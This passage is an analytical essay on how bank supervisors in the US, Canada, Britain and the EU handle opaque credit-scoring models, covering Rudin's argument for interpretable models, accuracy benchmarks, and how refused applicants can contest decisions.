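The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2 because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the April bulletin they promised to issue a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC used the same phrase in its spring risk report, as quoted in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Five federal agencies had already asked about banks' use of AI in March 2021, before banks had today's language models, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

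By June, bank examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title uses a recent executive order's new name for ordinary AI. The framework mainly addresses generative and agentic systems, and it covers their use in credit decisions. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much it does on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than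 an advanced model that only drafts memos.

Explainability is one of about ten factors in that classification, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm also notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. American banks therefore have a detailed account of how to validate logistic regression, which statisticians have understood for decades, but only a list of things an examiner might consider when they use a language model to rate applicants.

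The duty to give reasons for a refusal has no such exception. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a trade blog post from December 2026, recommends that auditors sample refusals involving AI and check whether the stated reasons match what caused each refusal. This is a good test, and more demanding than anything in SR 26-2, because it requires the bank to explain individual decisions.

### What other supervisors ask for in exchange for opacity

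The final *Guideline E-23* from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) looks stricter. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and will apply to insurers as well as banks. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, it does not prohibit any type of model, so a firm may use an opaque one. Firms asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation, and OSFI says in its covering letter that it added some throughout the model's life cycle. A firm's obligations depend on its size and complexity and on the risk. The law firm Torys (2025) emphasises data governance, expert staff and comprehensive documentation. A firm can use these safeguards to show that it built and controlled an opaque model carefully, even if it cannot explain what the model did.

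Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has had model risk principles in force since May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to calculate their own capital requirements with internal models. Banks sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and may count poor interpretability as a form of complexity. An opaque model can therefore fall into a higher tier, which requires more frequent and more intensive validation. This extra work gives a bank a reason to prefer a simpler model that performs about as well. Each bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for its whole framework, and should restrict a model's use when it finds serious deficiencies.

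Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues addressed the trade-off between explainability and performance most directly in *Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors. They point out that post-hoc explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and that strict explainability requirements could keep firms from using models that perform better. They suggest that supervisors might accept limited explainability if a model performs better and the firm has adequate safeguards.

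Tighter limits have been proposed for models that set a bank's capital, the money it must have available to absorb losses. Supervisors could confine opaque models to certain kinds of risk, or set a floor under the capital requirement they produce. Suppose the standard formula requires €100 million of capital, an opaque model requires only €55 million, and the floor is 70 percent of the standard figure. The bank must hold at least €70 million, whatever the model computes. A floor is attractive because it works even if nobody finds out why the model was wrong.

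The same idea could protect applicants, though these regimes do not require it. A bank could use its scorecard as a floor, approving everyone who passes it, and use the opaque model only to approve more applicants. Nobody would then be refused a loan because of a calculation that the bank's staff couldn't follow. The bank would lose the model's help in spotting bad risks that the scorecard misses, which is probably why it would not do this voluntarily.

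### Models that come from a vendor

The agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology of a model it buys. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new expectations for validating purchased models as streamlined. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, interprets them as a duty to understand the model "to the extent possible", and stresses that the bank is still responsible for the risk.

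A bank can learn a lot about a vendor's model without seeing how it works inside. It can run the model on its own past loans and compare the predictions with the repayments. It can also submit the same 1,000 test applications every month, since with most scoring models a changed score means that the vendor has changed something. But the bank can't learn from these tests what data the vendor used to train the model. If that data included the same loans, perhaps through a credit bureau, the model will predict repayment better in the test than in use.

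Most firms in the British survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances of safety, so many banks probably do less than this. A contract can help if the bank negotiates it early enough. Regulatory Council gives the example of a bank that buys an assistant to help analysts sort credit applications. The contract gives the bank no access to data explaining the assistant's outputs, so the bank may be unable to give truthful reasons in a refusal letter. But a small bank has little bargaining power over a large vendor, and supervisors put most of their pressure on the bank. Torys expects the pressure to reach vendors indirectly in Canada, as regulated firms pass their requirements on to them.

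American agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They extended the comment period in November, so the guidance is not final.

The EU's AI Act places duties directly on the vendor as provider. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, resist trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. The provider can build some oversight measures into the system and leave others for the deployer to carry out. For credit scoring,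 both articles apply only from December 2027.

The deployer receives instructions for using the system, but not the details of its internal workings. The provider has to describe the system's ability to explain its own outputs only "where applicable", so the provider of a system with no such ability may have little to hand over. A bank's validator would still gain a lot from the accuracy figures for different groups, which vendors otherwise have little reason to volunteer. The bank must also monitor the system in use, but Article 26(5) lets it fulfil that duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, which leaves part of the question of what monitoring is required to the bank's own supervisor.

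### Whom the regime protects

A rejected applicant gets none of these documents. American examiners' findings are confidential, and a bank has no duty to show its validation reports to customers. Critics can fairly object that the regime protects the bank's soundness but gives the affected person nothing.

The wording of SR 26-2 supports them. The agencies define model risk by its financial consequences and give portfolio size as an example of how to measure a model's exposure. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year, each of whom would have earned the bank $300 in profit. The bank loses $600,000, or 0.002 percent of its assets if it is at the $30 billion threshold. The error is negligible by the bank's measure, although 2,000 people went without a loan they should have had and are also missing from the outcomes analysis.

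The best reply is that supervisors can detect systematic errors that individuals can't. Suppose a data feed loses part of a customer's payment history when she changes her surname. Each woman affected would see at most one puzzling refusal. A validator who compared applicants with and without a recent name change would see the pattern, and a single repair to the feed would help everyone affected, including people who never thought to complain.

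Supervisors can do what the reply describes, but the reply holds only if they look for such errors and insist on repairs. That is now a weaker assumption in the United States. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact, the kind of comparison that would expose the fault with surnames. An examiner who finds the fault anyway still has to overcome the disclaimer in SR 26-2. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop other recent limits on supervisory criticism, though the concern was with risks that AI creates for the banks.

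Canadian examiners have a stronger basis for asking about people whom a model wrongly refuses, because OSFI's *Backgrounder* lists consumer protection, alongside financial stability, among the things that model risk can affect. Even in Canada, though, the applicant depends on an official deciding to ask about wrongful refusals.

Supervision also misses the opposite kind of error, a mistake in one person's record. If a clerk records one punctual payment as late, the mistake won't show up in a review of 10,000 loans, and only the borrower can notice it. A supervisor's file would not help her, but it could be very useful to someone who suspects that the model itself is faulty. The Idaho plaintiffs had to sue to get the kind of evidence that a validation report contains.

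## Whether high-stakes decisions should require interpretable models

Supervisors in the United States, Canada and Britain let banks use opaque credit models, provided the banks test and control them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) rejects this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She thinks organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because these need no separate explanation, and stop trying to explain opaque ones.

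### Rudin's argument

Her case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who make, receive or review a high-stakes decision need an explanation that is faithful to the model.
2. Post-hoc explanations of opaque models are not reliably faithful.
3. On the kind of data that most such decisions use, an interpretable model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one.
4. Organisations should therefore not use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision where an interpretable one will do.

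The conflicts and instability of SHAP and LIME support the second premise, but Rudin states it too strongly. She argues that every explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. That is true of an explanation of the whole model, but a single decision can have a short and exact explanation. Her appendix gives the example of a model that refuses a loan to anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as having four bad past accounts. Even if the list had hundreds of conditions, a refused applicant would need to see only the one she met. Few opaque models can be split into separate conditions like this, so a weaker form of the premise still holds.

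Rudin adds two practical complaints about COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Loomis case. The first is that its full calculation requires more than 130 answers. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake. This counts against long questionnaires more than against opacity, since a logistic regression with 130 inputs would have the same problem. The second complaint is more specific to opaque models. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see inside it may assume that seriousness is included. A judge using a scorecard would notice that it had no row for seriousness.

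### Recidivism and credit

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Rudin's best-known evidence is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. A program called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules, produced it from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest if the defendant

- is a man aged 18 to 20, or
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
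- has more than three prior offences.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On the Florida data, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, both for people who were arrested again and for people who were not. Readers can also easily spot problems in the list and object, for example, that the first rule treats young men differently from young women.

People often overestimate what the comparison shows about complexity, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand the tool if the company published it. The Florida result therefore shows that courts got no extra accuracy from a secret tool, but not that a neural network would do no better than three rules. For evidence on complex methods, Rudin relies on other studies, in which they predicted reoffending about as well as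 interpretable ones across many types of crime.

Rudin's credit example is more relevant. In 2018 FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Her team entered an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that the interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data. The organisers apparently had not expected this, since they had asked only for opaque models.

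### Why one dataset can have many good models

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect such results. For most datasets, many different models make nearly the same number of errors. Researchers call the collection of these models the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In symbols, it is

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is how much extra error the analyst will tolerate.

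If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which it must. Roughly, suppose every complex model has a simple one within some small distance. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and every model within that distance of it, then it also contains a simple one.

The set of models that perform about equally well tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical files have different outcomes. For example, one of two similar borrowers may lose her job and default, though nothing in her application could have predicted it. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why. Noise makes a complex model more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, so it does worse on new cases. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler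 class of models, a larger share of which perform about equally well.

This is a good explanation of why simple models often compete with complex ones, but it can't replace comparing them directly. The theorem assumes that simple models come close to complex ones, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. The choice of ε also matters, because an analyst who tolerates more error will always find more simple models "as good as" the best. The proof doesn't produce the model, and finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem, although CORELS solved the Florida case in under a minute.

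### How large the accuracy gap is

Most comparisons use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two defaulters have predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.12, and three borrowers who repaid have 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a borrower who repaid. The model ranks every pair correctly except 0.12 against 0.20, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. People often call a difference of 0.01 one "AUC point".

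Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets of the spreadsheet type that lenders and insurers use. Three of the datasets are close to the decisions at issue here:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| German loans | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Insurance policies | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.773 |

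An *additive model* replaces the straight lines of logistic regression with curves:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is a curve that a person can look at on a graph. The curve for age might fall steeply until 30 and then flatten. Some versions, including the one in the table, add terms for a few pairs of inputs. A points scorecard is a rough additive model with steps instead of curves, so a plain logistic regression may understate what a good scorecard can do. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) builds scorecards with the technique that produces tree ensembles, and reports that these scorecards lose very little accuracy in many cases.

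The additive model closes about nine-tenths of the gap between logistic regression and the best opaque model on the credit-card data, and about two-thirds on the insurance data. The differences on the German data are all smaller than the variation between test splits, so they are weak evidence either way. The third premise therefore looks fairly strong for credit if "interpretable" includes additive models, and noticeably weaker if it includes only linear models.

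Opaque models have improved since then. The best are now networks that companies train in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a lender's past cases, they can predict new ones without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the standings at the end of October 2026 for a newer benchmark of 142 datasets. On its classification tasks, the best opaque model has an Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, of 1,405, and the best linear model has 949. A gap this large means that the opaque model should beat the linear one on about 93 percent of datasets.

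This undercuts a claim in Rudin's (2025) *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that neural networks had not made noticeable progress on many noisy problems. But Elo doesn't measure the size of a win, and an AUC of 0.788 against 0.784 counts as one. The leaderboards also report how much lower the best model's error is than another model's, a measure that *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines. If error means 1 minus the AUC, the best model's error on the credit-card data is 17 percent lower than logistic regression's and only 2 percent lower than the additive model's. Across the newer benchmark's classification tasks, the best error averages 31 percent lower than the linear model's. None of the 41 entries there is an additive model, so the benchmark cannot show how much of that large gap one would close.

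Fixed benchmarks may also understate the benefits of interpretable models. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on any given version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the model, noticing something odd and correcting the records, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. Fixed benchmarks also leave out change over time. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found that an additive model had an advantage over a leading tree ensemble when the test data differed from the training data, as can happen when a recession changes who applies.

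Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the additive models that score best have such jagged curves and surfaces that practitioners cannot understand them or check them against what they know. Koike's simpler version matched the accuracy of standard additive models on six datasets and came close to that of additive models that include pairs of inputs. A bank may therefore be able to use a readable model with nearly the same accuracy, but it can't assume that every additive model is readable.

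### Twenty thousand loan applications

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, 15.2 percent of which ended in default within a year. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network reached 0.792. This 5.8-point gap is larger than on any of the three datasets above. It is also slightly larger than the 3 to 5 points that ensembles gained in a well-known 2015 comparison of 41 credit models, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

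The network also produced a larger disparity in approvals for a disadvantaged ethnic and social group than logistic regression did. Alcarva measured this with the disparate-impact ratio, the group's approval rate divided by that of other applicants. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and American employment regulators have long treated anything under 0.80 as a warning sign. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the network.

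The other results don't support reading this as a choice between an accurate model and a fair one. Logistic regression's ratio was already well below 0.80, even though the model did not use ethnicity or other sensitive characteristics. Adjusting the weight of past cases in training raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 1.1 points. Another method, which penalises a model if its outputs reveal who belongs to the group, did better than plain logistic regression on both measures, with a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765.

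The study shows that logistic regression, the most familiar interpretable model, can fall well short on real loan data, but it does not settle whether Rudin's third premise is false. Alcarva compared logistic regression with tree ensembles and neural networks but did not test an additive model, the obvious candidate for closing the gap. If an additive model closed nine-tenths of the gap, as it did on the credit-card data, it would reach about 0.786, but this would have to be tested on these applications.

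### Images and free text

The premise is weakest for X-rays, photographs and written documents. A single pixel means nothing, so a scorecard with a row for each pixel would be useless. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language. Her theory suggests that this is because these tasks have little random noise, which would otherwise limit the advantage of complex models. Whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, doesn't vary by chance. Complex models can also have an advantage on tabular data with little noise. In the TabArena tests, the additive model's typical error was nearly twice that of the best opaque model on data about the sound an aircraft wing makes in an airflow, which physics largely determines.

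For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts it has learned. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training data. Her team trained such networks to be about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The comparison determines the result, which makes it a better explanation than a post-hoc heat map. But another part of the network calculates the resemblance in a way nobody can follow. A radiologist could see which earlier scan the network had matched without learning what the two scans had in common.

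For text, Leonelli argues that Rudin's choice no longer exists in many fields, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". But a system that needs a language model to read a letter does not necessarily need one to decide the case. In Leonelli's benefits example, the language model only extracts facts such as income, residency and employment status, and the Bayesian network mentioned earlier draws the conclusion. A claimant could then check whether the system had recorded her income correctly, even if nobody could explain how it had read her letter. This arrangement works only if the decision depends on facts that someone can list, so it would not help much with a system that grades essays.

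### The asthma rule

Supporters of interpretable models often cite a pneumonia case. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced one stating that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the network, returned to the case with colleagues in 2015.

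The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pneumonia patient with asthma has a 20 percent chance of dying at home and a 5 percent chance in intensive care, while one without asthma has a 10 percent chance. For patients with asthma, the records reflect only the 5 percent risk. A model trained on these records will rank them as the safest patients, and a hospital that follows the model will send them home, where their risk is 20 percent.

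The researchers decided against using the network because it had presumably learned the same pattern, which they could not find and remove. A doctor could see and correct the asthma term in the additive model that Caruana's team built in 2015.

The case shows that a model can be accurate on past records and still be unsafe. The network would have passed accuracy tests on other patients from the same hospitals, because those patients had received the same care. The case also shows that reading a model can expose such a fault before anyone is harmed.

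The asthma case doesn't prove that interpretable models learn better rules, since the readable program learned the same rule as the opaque one. The doctors spotted the mistake because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. If the misleading rule had involved an obscure blood measurement, they might have read it and accepted it, a problem that Selbst and Barocas call non-intuitiveness. Removing one bad term also leaves any others in place, and there probably were others, because patients with different illnesses received different care.

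### Medicine's unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London draws a different lesson from the pneumonia case. In a 2019 essay, he points out that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care. He proposes stating exactly what a model is for, testing it for that use and forbidding other uses.

London argues that medicine rightly relies on treatments it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. Plausible explanations have also led doctors badly astray. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease returned, and stopped only after trials showed it was wrong. About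 nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each had a rationale. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. He regards a general preference for simpler but less accurate models as a prejudice that leads to deaths.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks that an explanation makes a model trustworthy. It is less effective against Rudin, who wants to know what the model computes, not why the pattern exists in nature. A doctor may not know why lithium works, but knows that the patient took it and how much. With an opaque model, people may not even know which inputs mattered in a given case.

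The comparison with drugs also depends on trials, which are rare for decision models outside medicine. In medicine, one trial tested an autonomous system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease in ordinary clinics, and a Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 80,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. None of the rules described earlier for lenders, employers or benefits offices requires a randomised trial. A bank's validators compare predictions with repayments only among people who got loans, which is closer to studying a drug only in the patients the manufacturer chose to treat.

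A lender could run a trial by randomly assigning applicants to one of two models and tracking the outcomes, but the result would answer only part of an applicant's question. Evidence that a treatment works goes a long way towards justifying it, because a patient and her doctor mostly want the same thing. Accurate prediction does much less to justify refusing an applicant, as the earlier example of postcodes illustrated. Applicants also usually cannot refuse assessment by the model, as a patient can refuse treatment.

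London's position is demanding, since he wants validation in varied settings, trials against current practice and continued auditing. Blackman reviews the medical debate and comes close to a compromise, finding a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

### The standard for human deciders

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that critics hold machines to a standard that people could not meet. A loan officer cannot report what happened in her brain when she refused an application. She gives reasons, and psychologists have often found that such reasons are reconstructions. Institutions accept them because people can discuss and act on them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the law should therefore ask a machine for reasons at the same level, not for a complete trace of its workings.

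A model is also easier to examine than a person in some ways. An inspector can submit the same application 10,000 times, changing only the applicant's age, and see how the decision changes. Nobody can do this with a loan officer, who would notice, get tired and perhaps change her mind.

But a model can spread a mistake much further than a person can. A loan officer who dislikes gaps in employment harms her own applicants, and they may do better at another branch. If the bank uses a model that penalizes those gaps, it harms every applicant who has one, and may also harm applicants at other banks that buy the same model. People who make decisions are also subject to checks, such as questioning and appeal, that nobody has yet matched for models.

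More importantly, a bank that already uses a statistical model is usually choosing between an opaque model and an interpretable one, rather than between an opaque model and a loan officer. The double-standard argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model to a scorecard that predicts equally well, even if it shows that the opaque model is no worse than the officer it replaced.

### Counting the people harmed by lower accuracy

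If the interpretable model predicts less accurately, choosing it harms some applicants. They are hard to identify, because a person whom a better model would have approved looks like any other refused applicant. Alcarva's figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that each model's scores follow bell curves of equal width among people who repay and people who default, and that the lender refuses the riskiest 20 percent. Out of 10,000 applicants, logistic regression would refuse about 1,320 who would have repaid, and the neural network about 1,200. The neural network would also approve about 120 fewer people who go on to default, which matters to them as well as to the bank.

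In medicine the harm can be much greater. Wadden cites a system that outperformed six doctors at predicting breast cancer. If a hospital rejected such a system because nobody could explain it, some women would learn of their cancer later than they might have.

These numbers deserve more attention than supporters of interpretable models usually give them, but they depend entirely on the size of the accuracy gap. With AUCs of 0.784 and 0.788, the same calculation gives a difference of about nine people in 10,000, and a data error that someone might have caught by reading the model could easily affect more people than that. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. In Alcarva's study, the more accurate network had the lower approval ratio for the disadvantaged group, at least before any correction.

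Some also argue that complex models help people whom traditional scoring excludes, but that benefit comes largely from new data. IFC's *Cracking the Credit Code* describes lenders that look beyond repayment history to transactions and other digital records, which could help someone who has never had a loan. An additive model can also use new data, such as a record of regular rent payments, so a lender should test whether the opaque model improves on an additive one when both use the same data.

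### Four possible rules

Each of the main policy options depends on a different assumption:

| Policy | What it requires | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No opaque models in listed decisions | Any accuracy lost matters less than being able to follow the model |
| Presumption | An interpretable model, unless the deployer proves that an opaque one is substantially better | Someone can compare the two fairly and say what counts as "substantially" |
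| Explanation duties alone | Any model, with a faithful account of each decision | Firms can produce faithful accounts, and other people can check and use them |
| Outcome testing alone | Any model that passes tests of accuracy and group differences | The tests cover everyone affected and everything that can be wrong |

A ban on opaque models would be simple to state and might reduce accuracy only slightly for most credit decisions, but it would do real damage in fields such as medical imaging. It would also push firms to argue that their models are interpretable, and Koike's jagged curves show how they might do it. Even *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, leaves an exception for cases where an opaque model is "absolutely necessary", though it expresses doubt that there are any.

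Europe and the United States now rely more or less on explanation duties alone. Rudin objected in 2018 that it was unclear whether the explanations had to be accurate. The CJEU has since answered that question for the GDPR, but applicants still cannot easily tell whether the explanation they receive is accurate.

Outcome testing is closest to London's position, and it can find problems that no individual could. It would have flagged both of Alcarva's original models, including the interpretable one. However, the asthma rule would have passed ordinary outcome testing, which also lacks repayment data for people who never got a loan. Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, describes fairness as preventing "unjustified" inequalities.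 A test can measure an inequality without establishing whether it is justified.

The presumption fits the evidence best, at least for decisions based on tabular data. Rudin proposes a version in which "no black box should be deployed" when an interpretable model performs equally well. Taken literally, this would now achieve very little, because the newest opaque models nearly always perform at least slightly better, and a firm could cite a lead of 0.001 to justify using one. A workable rule needs a minimum margin by which the opaque model must outperform the interpretable one, preferably measured in people wrongly refused or patients wrongly diagnosed. A legislature or supervisor would have to set that margin.

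The firm would also have an incentive to build a poor interpretable model so that the opaque one wins the comparison. A single careless attempt should not count, because the choice of method matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. A firm would therefore have to try several methods, some of which take much longer to train. Rudin's milder proposal, that firms publish the accuracy of the interpretable models they tried, would let outsiders see whether the effort was serious. A supervisor could go further and have an independent team try to match the opaque model on the same data.

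Under such a rule, a lender with the credit-card data would almost certainly have to use the additive model. The southern European lender could not yet defend its neural network, because beating logistic regression by 5.8 points does not show that the network would beat the best interpretable alternative. If the lender built a good additive model and the network still beat it by as much, the lender would have a reasonable case for using the network, but refused applicants would still need some way to contest its decisions.

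## What an affected person needs to contest a decision

Any lender, whether it uses a scorecard or a neural network, will sometimes refuse a person it should have accepted. *Contestability* is the practical ability to challenge such a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. *Recourse* means steps a person can take to get a different decision in future. Recourse advice covers what the applicant should change about herself, on the assumption that the refusal was right.

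The invented applicant has a missed payment on record, a short credit history and a low income. The model estimated her risk of default at 0.34, and the bank refuses anyone at 0.20 or above. Suppose she actually paid on time, but a clerk at her phone company recorded the payment as missed. The bank could still truthfully tell her that a longer credit history and a higher income would together have got her the loan. If she takes this as advice, she may spend years making up for the clerk's mistake.

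How much an affected person has to prove depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. An explanation may be enough for a review even if it is not enough to overturn the decision.

### Four grounds of challenge

| Ground | What would prove it | Attribution | Counterfactual |
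|---|---|---|---|
| The data were wrong | The record the model used, and proof of the true facts | May point to the false entry, but not to the effect of correcting it | Gives the effect of correcting the entry, if it covers that entry |
| The system was misapplied | The model's version and intended use, the cut-off in force, and the procedure staff had to follow | No help | Very little help |
| The rule is unlawful or unfair | The characteristics that changed the result, figures for different groups, and the bank's justification | Sometimes a lead | Sometimes strong evidence, if it varies the right characteristic |
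| The prediction was mistaken | Facts about the person that the model lacked or misread | Little help | May identify the pattern to dispute |

On the first ground, the applicant needs proof that she paid, such as a bank statement, and evidence that the error changed the result. A counterfactual provides that evidence by showing that, without the missed payment, the model gives a risk of 0.16 and the bank approves the loan. This should be enough to overturn the refusal, since the bank can hardly object to its own model's output.

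An attribution could mislead her. The Shapley value for her missed payment was 0.117, so the bank's complaints staff might subtract that from her risk of 0.34, get 0.223, and conclude that the bank would have refused her anyway. The subtraction is wrong because the missed payment interacts with her other problems, and removing it lowers her risk by 0.18.

Neither method helps if the explanation leaves out the false entry. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. She would spot the mistake if the bank told her to get the ratio below a limit she already meets, but it might send her a counterfactual that doesn't include the ratio. Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants the data on file and asking them to confirm it. This is simpler than any explanation method and can catch errors that an explanation omits.

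Explanations are nearly useless on the second ground because they describe what the model computed, not whether the bank should have relied on it. Under the earlier scorecard, the bank sends applicants who score from 190 to 209 to a loan officer. If its software automatically refused someone with 205 points, the refusal would break the bank's procedure even if every point on her sheet were correct. She would need to see that procedure and a record of what happened to her file. A shopkeeper whom the bank assessed with a model for salaried employees would need the document that states the model's intended use.

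A counterfactual can be very powerful in challenging an unlawful rule. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer might tell him only about the experience, on the grounds that it is a smaller change. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be free to rely on the counterfactual about race, and that it might be enough by itself to support a challenge.

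A test can miss discrimination if it doesn't change the right combination of characteristics. A Black woman who was rejected for a job might still be rejected if she were a white woman or a Black man, but get an interview if she were a white man. With k yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations to try, or 63 for six characteristics.

Many discrimination claims also need facts from outside the model. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Besides evidence that a better test result would have got him an interview, he needed to connect the result to his illness and show that the illness was not relevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point.

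The fourth ground is the hardest to prove. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the link between diet and fatigue is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. He can learn from a counterfactual about his diet that this is the link to dispute, but he needs medical knowledge to see why it doesn't fit him. Someone refused a loan has a further problem, because she cannot show that she would have repaid it. The best she can usually do is offer facts that the model lacked, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

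### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that popular explanation methods cannot establish that a decision was wrong. They distinguish two kinds of error. A loan refusal is *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is *epistemically* incorrect if the bank would have approved her under its own threshold, had it known her true details and the true probability that people with those details repay. An epistemically correct refusal can still be normatively incorrect, because some high-risk borrowers repay.

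People usually find fault with an explanation by comparing it with a rule of thumb. The paper covers three such pairings:

- a counterfactual, with the rule that very similar people should get the same decision
- a LIME explanation, with the rule that an input such as income should always push the result in one direction
- an Anchors explanation, with the rule that certain facts are reason enough for a decision

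For each pairing, a conflict provably reveals an error somewhere near the applicant, if certain conditions hold and the rule of thumb is right. The applicant's own decision can still be correct, as a constructed example shows.

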